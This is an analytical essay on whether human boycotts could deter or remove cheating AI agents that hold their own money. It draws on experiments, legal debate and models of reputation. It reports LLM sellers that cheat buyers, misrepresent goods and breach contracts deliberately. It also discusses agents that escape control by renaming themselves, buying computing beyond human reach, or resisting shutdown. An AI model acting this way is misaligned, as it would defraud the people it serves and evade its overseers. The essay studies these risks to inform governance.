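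But operators can't prevent everything their agents do. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare an operator to a supermarket chain whose employee murders people. If the law could punish only the chain, the employee, who is best able to prevent the crime, would have no reason to. Operators may not know an agent's real goals, and monitoring its every decision would cost more than the agent is worth. They may also be bankrupt, abroad or hard to find. A boycott works better than a court against an operator who is abroad, because customers don't need jurisdiction to stop buying, but they do need to know whose agent it is.

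### When the agent controls its own money

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that the technology already exists for an agent to receive payments into its own wallet and pay for the computing it runs on. Such an agent can keep running indefinitely under a boycott only if its income from traders outside the boycott covers its costs. For example, if it costs 3 a period to run, an agent that earns 4 can continue indefinitely, while one that earns 2 will stop when its savings run out.

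A boycott could therefore remove a cheating agent from the market even if the threat of a boycott had not deterred it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) lists removing a faulty AI system, alongside deterrence, among the purposes of a sanction. A boycott serves neither purpose if the agent can cover its costs by trading in an outside market.

Leibo and colleagues also cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, so giving them property would make it possible to deter them. Such deterrence works only if the risk of losing property affects an agent's choices.

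Fully independent agents still seem to be hypothetical. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that keeps paying for its servers years after its owner dies. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a wallet lets an agent trade without human approval but doesn't make it independent, because its operator can still shut down the model or the servers.

### When money is only a means

Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* that fines and loss of reputation may not deter AI agents. These penalties work on people because people want money and standing. An AI agent pursues whatever its design and instructions lead it to, which may include neither. Kolt draws on the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that a penalty can deter a robot only if its algorithm treats the penalty as something to avoid.

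Kolt thinks that building such motives into AI agents could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm through incompetence. A customer service agent that gives wrong answers to unfamiliar questions won't improve under threat, although customers still protect themselves by avoiding it.

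Arbel and colleagues answer that an agent doesn't have to value money for its own sake. It needs money, energy and computing power to achieve any goal it has, so a competent agent will avoid behaviour that loses it more of these than it gains. They compare this to how fines deter companies.

Their answer is more convincing for long projects than for short ones. Suppose an agent wants to finish a project as soon as possible and has no use for money after that. As in the earlier examples, it earns 7 a period honestly, 20 by cheating once, and 2 a period after exclusion. If the project costs 20, the agent can pay for it by cheating once, and it won't need the income it loses to the boycott. Honest work is faster only if the project costs more than about 25. If the agent can earn 6 a period from outsiders after exclusion, instead of 2, the project must cost more than 98 for honest work to be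 faster. An outside market can therefore weaken the threat of exclusion even for an agent that doesn't care about being rich.

Arbel and colleagues argue that today's AI systems already pursue goals that differ somewhat from those of their makers and users, because training, instructions and accumulated memories shape those goals. But the operator usually still owns the money, so a boycott costs the operator income. It affects the agent's goal only if the operator responds by giving the agent fewer resources.

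### Do AI agents respond to what they could lose?

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested how AI agents behave when sellers know more than buyers. In each market, four sellers competed for four buyers, and all eight were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and couldn't tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer. Sellers could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, or by giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. Buyers who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

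Some of these markets lasted 16 rounds. In half the conditions, the sellers kept the same labels throughout, so a buyer could recognise a seller who had cheated it before. Buyers couldn't warn each other, so the experiment allowed bilateral punishment but not a boycott.

When sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, they chose the cheap treatment for almost every big problem, even when buyers could recognise them. The four buyers together earned about $55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognise these sellers, compared with $160 when they could not and $102 if they had all stayed out. Buyers who could recognise the sellers kept going back to those who had cheated them if prices were low enough. When sellers had no stated objective, however, recognition raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184.

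Erlei and Meub suggest that outside options have a limited effect on such models, but their comparison with humans makes this look less peculiar to AI. In an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with nearly the same rules, human buyers who could recognise sellers earned an average of 0.94 a round, also less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out. People did punish a little more effectively, as recognition reduced the share of big problems that human sellers undertreated from 73% to 64%, while the share for self-interested AI sellers stayed at 100%.

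The AI buyers didn't always ignore their outside option either. When they traded only once, under rules that let sellers cheat, they almost always stayed out unless the sellers' instructions were to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. Those sellers charged so little that they lost money, about 1 a round each in the 16-round markets. They could have avoided the loss by charging too much for anyone to buy, but they were following instructions that did not tell them to make a profit.

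The theory of exclusion assumes that a potential cheat compares what it earns now with what it would earn after being shut out. If an AI seller doesn't make that comparison, how much it could earn in an outside market won't affect whether it cheats. The size of the outside market would then matter only to the operator, or to whether the agent can stay in business. This is an inference, because nobody in the experiment could exclude a seller or offer it another market.

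The sellers' instructions had a much larger effect than their reputations. Sellers prompted to care only about fairness between buyer and seller undertreated fewer than 5% of big problems. Operators write these instructions, which is a good reason to boycott the operators.

Other recent experiments suggest that many models respond weakly to future punishment. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had groups of four AI players decide how much of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot each round. Letting players pay to punish one another slightly reduced contributions, whereas it raises them in experiments with people. The prompt told the models which round was the last, but they kept contributing in it, even though no punishment could follow. Teo used fairly small models from the Qwen 2.5 family. In a benchmark of 25 models by Affonso, which Teo cites, the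 models did start cheating in the last round, so some models evidently change their behaviour when they can no longer be punished.

People also cooperate more when they expect to meet the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in its human data, but most of the open-source models it tested either cooperated heavily whether or not partners changed, or cooperated more when they did. In *CoopEval* (2026), showing AI players each other's past conduct produced less cooperation than repeated play with the same partner. Reputation also tended to work better when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what the honesty condition predicts.

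AI sellers seem to respond better to an immediate loss than to bad ratings. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that sellers running on GPT-4o, an older model, misrepresented their goods when ratings were the only deterrent. They did so less when a buyer who proved the deception could take a deposit from them. This may be because losing the deposit reduces profit on the current sale, while a bad rating affects only later sales. However, the deposit also compensated buyers for checking, which may have contributed to the difference.

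### Relaunching under a new name

Even an operator who cares about money has little to fear from a boycott if the same agent can return under another name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which replaces a failed firm to escape its liabilities. In the running example, cheating brings in 13 more than honest work, so at δ = 0.9 the operator is deterred only if changing the agent's name costs at least 14.4 in the next period. An agent with years of good reviews might have that much to lose, but a new one probably wouldn't.

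Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed the harm to a community when people can change names freely. In their model, a fraction r of a large population leaves each period and newcomers replace them. Two people who cooperate earn 1 each, someone who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and two people who cheat each other earn nothing. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each name. Punishing a cheat in the following period is enough to keep people honest if names are permanent, but a cheat who can change names freely comes back as a newcomer.

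The community can respond by making newcomers "pay their dues". Established members cheat a cooperating newcomer with probability q, and cooperate otherwise. Ignoring mistakes, an established member then earns 1 + rq a period on average and a newcomer earns 1 − 2(1−r)q, so changing names costs (2−r)q. Cheating brings in 1 extra today, and the cheat has a 1−r chance of still being there to pay the dues. Honesty therefore pays if

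(1−r)(2−r)q ≥ 1.

If a tenth of the population changes each period, q has to be about 0.58. An honest newcomer then makes a small loss in the first period, while established members earn about 1.06. On average, the community loses r/(2−r) of the gains from full cooperation, or about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers have to take the first-period loss because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

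This loss could be larger among AI agents if honest ones also come and go quickly. If a quarter of the population is replaced each period, the loss rises to about 14%. Once the replacement rate r passes about 0.38, even cheating every newcomer (q = 1) doesn't deter name changes.

Charging for new names avoids this waste, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee hurts some people more than others. A fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor people who would have been honest. Similarly, a fee high enough to stop a large company from relaunching an agent under a new name could keep a hobbyist from launching a first one. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identity that each person can obtain only once.

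In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated this kind of renaming in a used-car market with twelve AI sellers and twelve AI buyers. One cheat ran several of the sellers. Whenever the share of positive votes for one of its names fell below 30%, it replaced that name with a new one that started at 80%. With nine of the twelve names, the cheat took 10% to 17% of revenue, depending on the buyers' model. This shows that the buyers avoided many of its offers, but they also made fewer bids, about 6 a round compared with 10 when the cheat had three names. The simulation fixed the rule for changing names in advance, so it doesn't show whether an AI agent would choose to change names.

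Dues deter renaming only if established traders treat newcomers worse than they treat traders with good records. But the models in *CoopEval* cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. If AI buyers behave this way in real markets, a trader could benefit from taking a new name.

It may also be unclear what to boycott. Arbel and colleagues describe agents that split into many copies, share a goal and then disappear, so a sanction can easily fall on the wrong copy. Customers could refuse to deal with any agent built on the same model, but that would also punish honest operators who use it. Boycotting only the operator responsible avoids this, if customers can identify it.

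## Could an AI agent live on trade with other AI agents alone?

At present, an AI agent could not live on trade with other AI agents alone. However much it earns from them, it has to buy computing and electricity, and people or the companies they own sell nearly all of both. But the customers who boycott a cheating agent are rarely its suppliers, so the agent's dependence on humans doesn't automatically make the boycott effective.

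### What an agent has to buy

An agent needs five things to keep running:

| Input | Usual supplier today | How the supplier could refuse | How an agent might get round this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | A cloud company, or the operator's own machines | Close the account or switch off the machine | Rent from another host |
| Access to an AI model | The company that developed the model | Withdraw access | Run a model that anyone can download |
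| Electricity | A power company, usually through a data centre | Cut off the building | Move to another data centre |
| Network connection | An internet provider, usually through a data centre | Cut off the building | Move to another data centre |
| A way to hold money | A bank, an exchange or the issuer of a digital token | Close the account or freeze the money | Use a currency that has no issuer |

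Power companies and internet providers can't easily cut off a single agent. Their customer is usually the data centre, and cutting that off would also stop everyone else who uses the building. In practice, whoever runs the machine decides whether to cut the agent off.

A developer has less control over a model if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that users can download such models to their own computers and change them. An agent with its own copy doesn't need the developer's permission to keep running, but it does need a powerful enough computer.

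*The Agent Economy* proposes a way for agents to buy their own computing. Owners of suitable hardware would list it on a blockchain, and agents would bid for it with tokens they had earned. Agents would buy electricity in a similar way, with smart meters recording their use. The proposal describes these arrangements as closed loops in which agents maintain themselves without human financial intermediaries. But it removes people only from the payment process. They would still own the hardware and the power stations, and could refuse to sell. Refusal would be harder to organise in such a market, though, because an agent would need only one willing owner among many.

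### Who can freeze an agent's money?

Most x402 payments use USDC, the dollar token issued by Circle. Circle's *USDC Terms* allow it to block any address that it decides, at its sole discretion, may be associated with illegal activity or a breach of the terms. The terms list fraud as an illegal activity, so cheating could give Circle grounds to block an agent's address.

A separate policy that Circle had published by April 2024 is much narrower. It allows the company to block an address only to protect the security of the token network or to comply with the law or an official order. A blocked address can neither send nor receive Circle's tokens, so its whole balance is frozen. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* describes the same two grounds and adds that the orders must come from US or French authorities.

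Under this policy, the victim would normally need a court or a regulator to act before a freeze. A customer complaint or a boycott would not be enough. This limits how useful a freeze is for community enforcement, since few people would go to court over a payment of a fifth of a cent.

If Circle blocks an AI agent's address, the agent's trading partners can also be affected, because Circle's terms allow it to freeze USDC that someone receives from a blocked address. This gives other AI agents a reason not to trade with the blocked agent, much like a second-order sanction. Circle also tells developers that it acts against any wallet on its platform that trades with an address under US sanctions.

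Circle also controls who can exchange USDC for ordinary dollars directly with the company. Only people and institutions with a verified account can do so, and Circle can refuse to open one. Anyone who holds USDC must also confirm that they are at least 18, which an AI agent acting for itself can't truthfully do. The tokens can still move between addresses because the blockchain doesn't check who controls each address. An agent without an account can spend its USDC with anyone who accepts it, or find an account holder willing to exchange it.

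*Whitepaper（Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk）* (2026) reports that the issuers Tether and Paxos also reserve the right to freeze tokens, even those kept in private wallets. An agent could instead hold bitcoin, which has no issuer, but it would then have to accept price swings and find suppliers who take bitcoin.

### Can an AI agent own property or sign a contract?

Under current law, an AI agent generally can't make contracts or own money in its own name. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* explains that the parties to a contract usually need legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties. People and companies have it. When an agent makes a purchase for its operator, the operator is the party to the contract. An agent that controls its own wallet can spend the money in it, but the law doesn't recognise the agent as the owner.

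Someone else may therefore have a claim to whatever the agent earns. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical "orphan" AI that sells medical diagnoses using software patented by the firm that created it. The AI can't set up a company under existing rules, because a company needs legal persons to manage it. Even if the law allowed it to, the firm could recover the value of the unauthorised use of its patents. Since the business depends entirely on those patents, its output would in effect belong to the firm.

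An agent without legal standing also can't take a dishonest partner to court. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a market research agent that pays for data and never receives it. At present, a person or company would have to sue for a refund on the agent's behalf. *The Agent Economy* suggests using a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that would hold the payment until the seller proves it has done the work. This should work for calculations that a program can check, but it helps less with a long lease on a data center, where the parties may disagree about things no program can observe.

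The agent needs a person or company to sign agreements like these for it, so people who want to exclude the agent can put pressure on that signatory. But the agent needs only one willing signatory, who may be abroad or have no other dealings with the people organising the boycott.

In mid-2026 Argentina's government tried to reduce this dependence by sending Congress a bill to allow companies run by AI agents. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), such a company could hold assets and sign contracts with no human shareholders, but a human would still be liable for its debts. The president's office, the Presidencia de la Nación, defended the plan by arguing that legal personhood gives an organisation its own net worth and centralises its legal relationships. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that the plan would give AI-run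 firms access to financial and political systems. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that by August the government had backed down and AI companies would have to name a responsible person.

Some lawmakers want to rule out personhood for AI. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports on a bill that would do this and also stop people using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that granting personhood to the most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that would exclude any agent set up to act on its own behalf. If an agent became separated from its owner, its credentials would eventually expire, and every service that used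 the register would turn it away.

Legal personhood would not necessarily make an agent harder to punish. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make AI agents accountable. The law could register each agent to a human who answers for it, or treat the agent as a legal person whose assets a court can seize. As a legal person, the agent could sign its own electricity contract, but its victims could also sue it directly, so they would depend less on a boycott. Leibo and colleagues compare this to maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship when its owner is far away or hard to identify.

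### What is income from AI partners worth?

Suppose an agent receives 10 a period from human customers and spends 3 on running costs, which leaves the 7 of the running example. If it cheats, people stop buying from it, but AI partners pay it 9, which leaves 6 after running costs. The threat of exclusion deters cheating only if the agent would be left with no more than 5.6 a period, so a boycott by human customers alone would not deter this agent.

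Now suppose everyone who sells computing also refuses to deal with the agent. It can't run, so it can't do the work its AI partners would pay for, and its outside option falls from 6 to zero. Even an honest income of 2 would then be enough to keep it honest.

Not every supplier has to refuse for the threat to work. If a go-between buys computing for the agent and charges extra, the threat works again once running costs rise above about 3.44, an increase of roughly 15%, which leaves the agent with less than 5.6 of the 9 it receives. Having to exchange its tokens at a bad rate would have a similar effect, because the 9 its partners pay would buy less.

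As AI takes over more of the supply, the agent is more likely to find someone who will sell to it. Suppose each of the five inputs has ten suppliers, and each supplier has the same independent chance of ignoring the boycott. If that chance is 10%, the agent can get all five inputs about 12% of the time. At 20% it can get them about 57% of the time, and at 50% almost always. But if one input has only one supplier, the agent's chance of getting all five can't be higher than the chance that this supplier will sell. So a few inputs with very few sellers could matter more than the share of the whole economy that AI runs.

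An AI-run supplier won't necessarily ignore a boycott, either. If people own it, they can instruct it not to trade with the boycotted agent, as the staff in Anthropic's office market could have instructed their agents. It could also face pressure from its own suppliers. For example, an AI-run data centre that buys power from a human-owned company could lose that power if the company objects to one of the data centre's customers.

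### Why permeability works in both directions

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, classifies AI agent economies by origin and permeability. People may plan an agent economy, for example to run safe experiments, or it may emerge as more businesses start using agents. Permeability is how freely effects pass between the agent economy and the human one. In an emergent, fully permeable economy, agents simply take part in the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this unless people deliberately choose otherwise.

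They mainly worry about crises that spread. Automated trading is thought to have helped cause the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices, and a similar failure among AI agents could harm people if the two economies were closely connected. One of their suggestions is a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight when anyone exchanges it for ordinary money.

One of their examples shows why they don't recommend complete separation. Two AI assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, and the other pays it in the agents' currency, which the first can spend on a later request. The currency is useful to the assistants because it helps them get things like holiday accommodation. If no owner of such things would honour deals made with the currency, the agents could still pay each other, but the payments would do nothing for their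 users.

Permeability therefore lets an excluded agent turn its earnings into electricity and computing, but people can refuse to sell it anything it buys from them. Less permeability would protect the agent from such refusals, but would also cut it off from what people sell.

The effect of permeability on a boycott depends on what crosses the boundary. An excluded agent is safest when goods and money cross freely but news of its cheating doesn't. Tokens that anyone can hold and names that an agent can easily change would produce roughly this combination. A boycott is strongest when news travels freely and people control the exchange of goods and money. (Tomašev and colleagues don't discuss boycotts, so this is an inference from their framework.)

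A planned economy could make exclusion easier by sending all currency exchange through a few supervised exchanges. An economy that emerges by itself will probably have many, and one that serves excluded agents can undo the refusals of the others. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that permeability in general results from many people's choices and that no single actor controls it. Changing it requires people to solve a collective action problem, as a boycott does. Still, trade that gets around a refusal weakens it only if there is enough of that trade, as the embargo of Bruges in 1358 showed.

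### Could AI production close on itself?

Humans could not punish an agent economy by refusing to trade with it if it produced everything it needed. *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, gives an early version of this idea. In it, a company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its workers with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm. An automated investment fund then buys the company, which ends up selling its batteries to operators of trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. Most of these steps look like good business decisions, but by the end hardly any humans are involved.

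Alexander also imagines a smaller loop between two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other indefinitely, even if nobody else wanted either product.

Whether such a loop can keep going depends on how much it uses up. Suppose that mining a tonne of steel wears out a tenth of a robot, and that building a robot takes 4 tonnes. Each tonne then costs 0.4 tonnes to replace, and the companies can use the rest to expand. If a robot took 12 tonnes, each tonne would cost 1.2 tonnes to replace and the loop would run down. The number of robots used per tonne, multiplied by the number of tonnes per robot, must be no more than 1. Even a very efficient loop will stop if each robot also needs a chip that only people make and they refuse to sell it. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from the blog post.)

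Alexander doubts that anyone would build such a loop on purpose. The first companies have to sell to humans and later ones sell to earlier ones, so all of them ultimately exist to meet human demand. Humans also put up the original capital, which should make them the "stockholders of last resort". He thinks a closed loop could form by accident, or because somebody rich set up an organisation with aims of its own, such as supporting mathematical research. He didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably arrive before a whole economy could form around it.

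Excluded agents could become hard to punish long before AI agents could produce everything they need without humans. Another of Alexander's examples is a ride-sharing app that nobody runs. It takes a small cut of each fare and offers some of the money to anyone who lends it processing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running. It would still need human drivers and passengers, but they might be too numerous and scattered to organise a boycott.

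In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy even without a closed loop of trade among AI agents. The economy now depends on people as buyers and workers. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. People can use this position deliberately, through boycotts and strikes, but Kulveit and colleagues think people's ordinary choices about what to buy and where to work matter more. If AI replaces human labour, people lose wages and therefore much of their spending power, and strikes achieve little.

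If AI customers provided four fifths of an agent's income and ignored a boycott, the agent would have little to fear even if every human customer joined. In the running example, exclusion stops working once customers who ignore it provide 79% of the agent's income. People could be richer than they are today and still be too small a part of the market to punish anyone by refusing to buy. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss of influence amid continued prosperity "relative disempowerment". In a worse case, which they call "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

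People who can no longer punish an AI agent as customers may still be able to do so as owners. Someone who owns a power station can refuse to supply an agent even if AI runs the station and buys most of its electricity. But if the agent pays well, the owner will be tempted to keep selling to it, like any merchant who is asked to join a boycott. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people may keep a share of the wealth by owning capital, but they think it will be hard to turn this ownership into control. AI systems may make decisions too quickly for owners to supervise, and companies that insist on human oversight may lose business to those that don't. They also suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

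These arguments are about where current incentives lead, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how soon we might get there. Their figures for consumer spending and wages show that people still have a great deal of influence in the economy. Recorded trade among AI agents is also far too small to support a chain of production.

### An example with three traders

Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, work through a small example of an AI that can live without human trade. There are two humans, whom we can call Anna and Ben, and one AI, which could also stand for all the AI agents that a company controls. They share a single coin. Whoever holds it can spend it once per period, and its value to them depends on who they buy from:

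| Who spends the coin | On the AI | On Anna | On Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | – | 5 |
| Ben | 80 | 100 | – |
| The AI | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |

The AI always does best by buying from itself. It then pays itself, so it keeps the coin forever. Yang and colleagues show that if the humans are patient enough, Anna will buy only from Ben and Ben only from Anna. Neither can do better by switching to the AI while the other two carry on as before.

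For Anna, this means giving up something worth 100 for something worth 5. If she buys from the AI, she receives 100 once and never gets the coin back. If she buys from Ben, he spends the coin on her in the next period, and she can spend it again in the period after that. Her purchases are then worth 5 + 5δ² + 5δ⁴ + … = 5/(1−δ²), which is more than 100 only if δ is above about 0.975. At the δ of 0.9 used in the running example, buying from Ben is worth only about 26, so she buys from the AI. Ben prefers to buy from Anna however impatient he is, because she gives him 100 immediately and the AI gives him only 80.

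The example shows that people can have a selfish reason to avoid a very good seller if it never spends its earnings on them. It doesn't show that an AI could support itself, because Yang and colleagues assume this when they let the AI earn 1,000 without buying anything from a human. All the values are illustrative. Nobody cheats in the example, so Anna and Ben are protecting their own future income, not punishing anyone.

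The AI still depends on people at the start. Under the rules of the example, it can't work even for itself until it has the coin. If Anna and Ben hold the coin and trade only with each other, the AI gets nothing. But once either of them has bought from it, they can't make it stop working, so a boycott that begins after the AI has cheated a customer would come too late.

This changes if the AI needs something that only a human sells. Suppose the AI has to spend the coin on electricity from Anna every time it is paid. She can then buy from the AI every other period and receive 100 each time, so she no longer has a reason to prefer Ben, whatever the value of δ. She can also stop the AI by refusing to sell it electricity.

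## Would other AI agents deal with one that humans had excluded?

An AI agent that people have excluded can stay in business only if other AI agents will trade with it. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would. Experiments have studied how language models treat partners who have cheated, and whether the models favour AI over people, but none involved a boycott organised by people.

### Why AI buyers might refuse

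AI buyers have a selfish reason to avoid a known cheat, because it might cheat them too. Language models do seem to consider a trading partner's reputation when they have that information. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (2025) compared five models with human participants, using 43,200 simulations. The models made more favourable decisions about people described as competent and honest, and they reacted to these descriptions more strongly and consistently than the human participants. A seller with a bad record could therefore lose more business among AI buyers than among people. However, the models were judging people rather than other AI agents, and they had no reason to doubt the descriptions.

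Most AI buyers also have operators, who can tell them whom to avoid. People can threaten to boycott an operator whose agent keeps buying from a cheat, since most operators sell to people, live among them and are subject to their courts. Medieval guilds, by contrast, had little power over outsiders who never traded with their members.

Many AI agents run on models from a few developers. If a developer trained its model not to deal with agents on a public list, every trader that used the model might join the boycott at once. Suppose an excluded agent approaches ten AI traders, each with a 10% chance of ignoring the boycott. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will trade is about 65%. If all ten run on the same model and always decide alike, the chance is 10%.

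This works only if operators use models trained that way. An operator who wants to trade with excluded agents can choose another model, or download one and retrain it. Models already differ widely in how they treat others. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical AI agents could each contribute up to 20 tokens to the group. With no manager and no communication, agents running on Claude always cooperated, those on DeepSeek cooperated 64% of the time, and those on Qwen never did.

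### Why they might trade anyway

Like the Maghribis, AI agents could have reason to ignore complaints from outsiders. A person who never deals with AI buyers loses nothing by misleading them, and a competitor might pay for false accusations.

An AI buyer may learn little about its own risk of being cheated from people's complaints, even true ones. Suppose an agent sells people market reports with invented figures because few customers check the figures. An AI buyer might compare every figure with its source within seconds, so the agent would gain nothing by cheating it. People might also boycott an agent for taking their jobs, and that would give AI buyers no reason to distrust it.

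Complaints may not reach AI buyers. Only AI agents can post on Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, while people can only read it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, analysed its first 122,438 posts and found that agents had few links to each other and that a small number of accounts got most of the attention. A cheated person would need an agent to post a warning there, and most warnings would probably get little notice.

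For very small purchases, checking a seller's record may cost more than it saves. If a purchase costs a fifth of a cent and a check costs a tenth of a cent, checking saves money only if the buyer thinks it has more than an even chance of being cheated. A marketplace that earns a fee on every sale might also attract excluded sellers by not checking their records.

### How large a discount would deter cheating?

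Exclusion can deter cheating even if AI buyers still trade with an agent that has cheated. They may only need to pay it less than they pay others.

The agent in the previous section received 10 a period from people and spent 3 on running costs. Suppose AI agents would replace all of that business if people excluded it, but would pay a known cheat a fraction d less. Its outside option would be 10(1−d) − 3. With δ = 0.9 and α = 20, the honesty condition becomes

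7 ≥ 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × [10(1−d) − 3],

so d must be at least about 14.4%. The AI partners in the previous section paid only 10% less than people had, which is not enough.

Whether buyers would insist on a 14.4% discount depends on how likely they think the seller is to cheat them. Suppose the service is worth 12 to a buyer, who gets nothing if the seller cheats. The buyer can get the same service from an honest seller for 10, so it will deal with the cheat only if the price is lower by at least 12 times the added risk of being cheated. A 14.4% discount takes 1.44 off the price, which makes up for an added risk of about 12 percentage points. If the buyer can withhold payment until it has checked the work, it runs little risk and has no reason to demand much of a discount.

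A cheat may not have to accept lower prices forever. In the model in *Tempting the Agent*, an agent that cheats falls back to a worse reputation and can then rebuild it. To deter cheating, the discount in the example would have to be about 22% if it lasted ten periods, or about 35% if it lasted five. No discount lasting only one period could deter the agent, because even working for nothing in that period would lose it only 9 in today's terms, while cheating brings in 13 more than honest work.

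*Tempting the Agent* also points out that a good reputation can increase the temptation to cheat, because it brings the agent more business to steal from. If the agent could steal 40 instead of 20, the permanent discount would have to be about 37%.

A marketplace that hides sellers' records spreads the cost of cheats over everyone. Suppose buyers would demand a 30% discount from a known cheat, and a fifth of the sellers have cheated before. If buyers can't tell which ones, they will take 6% off everyone's price, which is too little to deter cheating. Honest sellers then have a reason to move to a marketplace that shows their records. As they leave, cheats make up more of those who remain, and once they reach about 48%, the shared discount is large enough for exclusion to deter cheating again. A marketplace that asks no questions may therefore become a poor refuge, unless purchases are so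 small that honest sellers would rather accept the discount than pay to prove their record. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

### How language models treat partners who cheat

AI agents can organise a boycott among themselves. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), they played a game in which one player could accept a loss to give another a larger gain. No pair met twice, so only third parties could punish a player who gave nothing. In some versions, the recipient posted a public message about how the other player had behaved.

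Without these messages, agents running on the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, never gave anything. With messages, they gave 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. They also gave more when future payoffs counted for more, which matches the honesty condition's prediction but contrasts with the *CoopEval* results.

Zhu and colleagues then added a player that never gave or posted anything. The others gave it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two players never gave, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the other players still earned more than these two, because the others compared the messages with their own experience.

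All the messages came from AI agents in the game, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would believe people outside it. It suggests that a warning has to be in a form the agents understand. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, without telling the players which was good, cooperation fell sharply.

AI agents also punish partners who have cheated them directly. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested them as customers and suppliers in settings such as catering and hotel cleaning. When a partner broke the contract, the agents broke it in return in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. But they also often broke contracts with partners who had kept them, and a preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate. If AI customers behaved this way in real markets, some would cheat an excluded agent,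 so it could earn less from them than one would expect from the number of customers.

Other models may cooperate too readily to enforce a boycott. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Qwen cooperated in every round, even when its partners kept changing, so it might also deal with an agent that had cheated. But agents running on Qwen never cooperated in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. The games were different, and the versions of Qwen may have been too, so a model's behaviour in one experiment is a poor guide to how it would treat an excluded agent.

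### Do AI buyers prefer AI sellers?

AI buyers might also deal with an excluded agent because they favour other AI systems. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five language models choose between a human-written and an AI-written description of the same item, for 109 products, 100 academic papers and 250 films. The models chose the AI-written product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. When GPT-4 had written the product descriptions, the models chose them 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

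Preferring AI-written text is very different from favouring AI trading partners. The models chose between texts about the same item and didn't know how any seller had behaved. People can also ask an AI to write their sales pitches, and Laurito and colleagues warn of a bias towards "LLM-assisted humans" as well as AI agents. Such a bias would help an excluded agent compete with people who write their own pitches, but not with honest AI agents, whose pitches would read much the same.

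The excluded agent couldn't count on special treatment from buyers running on its own model, either. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed the data and found that models chose their own writing about 1.9 percentage points more often than one would otherwise expect, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The analysis could easily have missed an effect of 3 points or less, but the general preference for AI writing is more than ten times that size.

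In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested group loyalty more directly. They put 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups and asked each agent to divide points between two recipients. When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents gave more to members of their own group. This favouritism disappeared when the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human, but it could persist when agents were unsure whether the others were really people.

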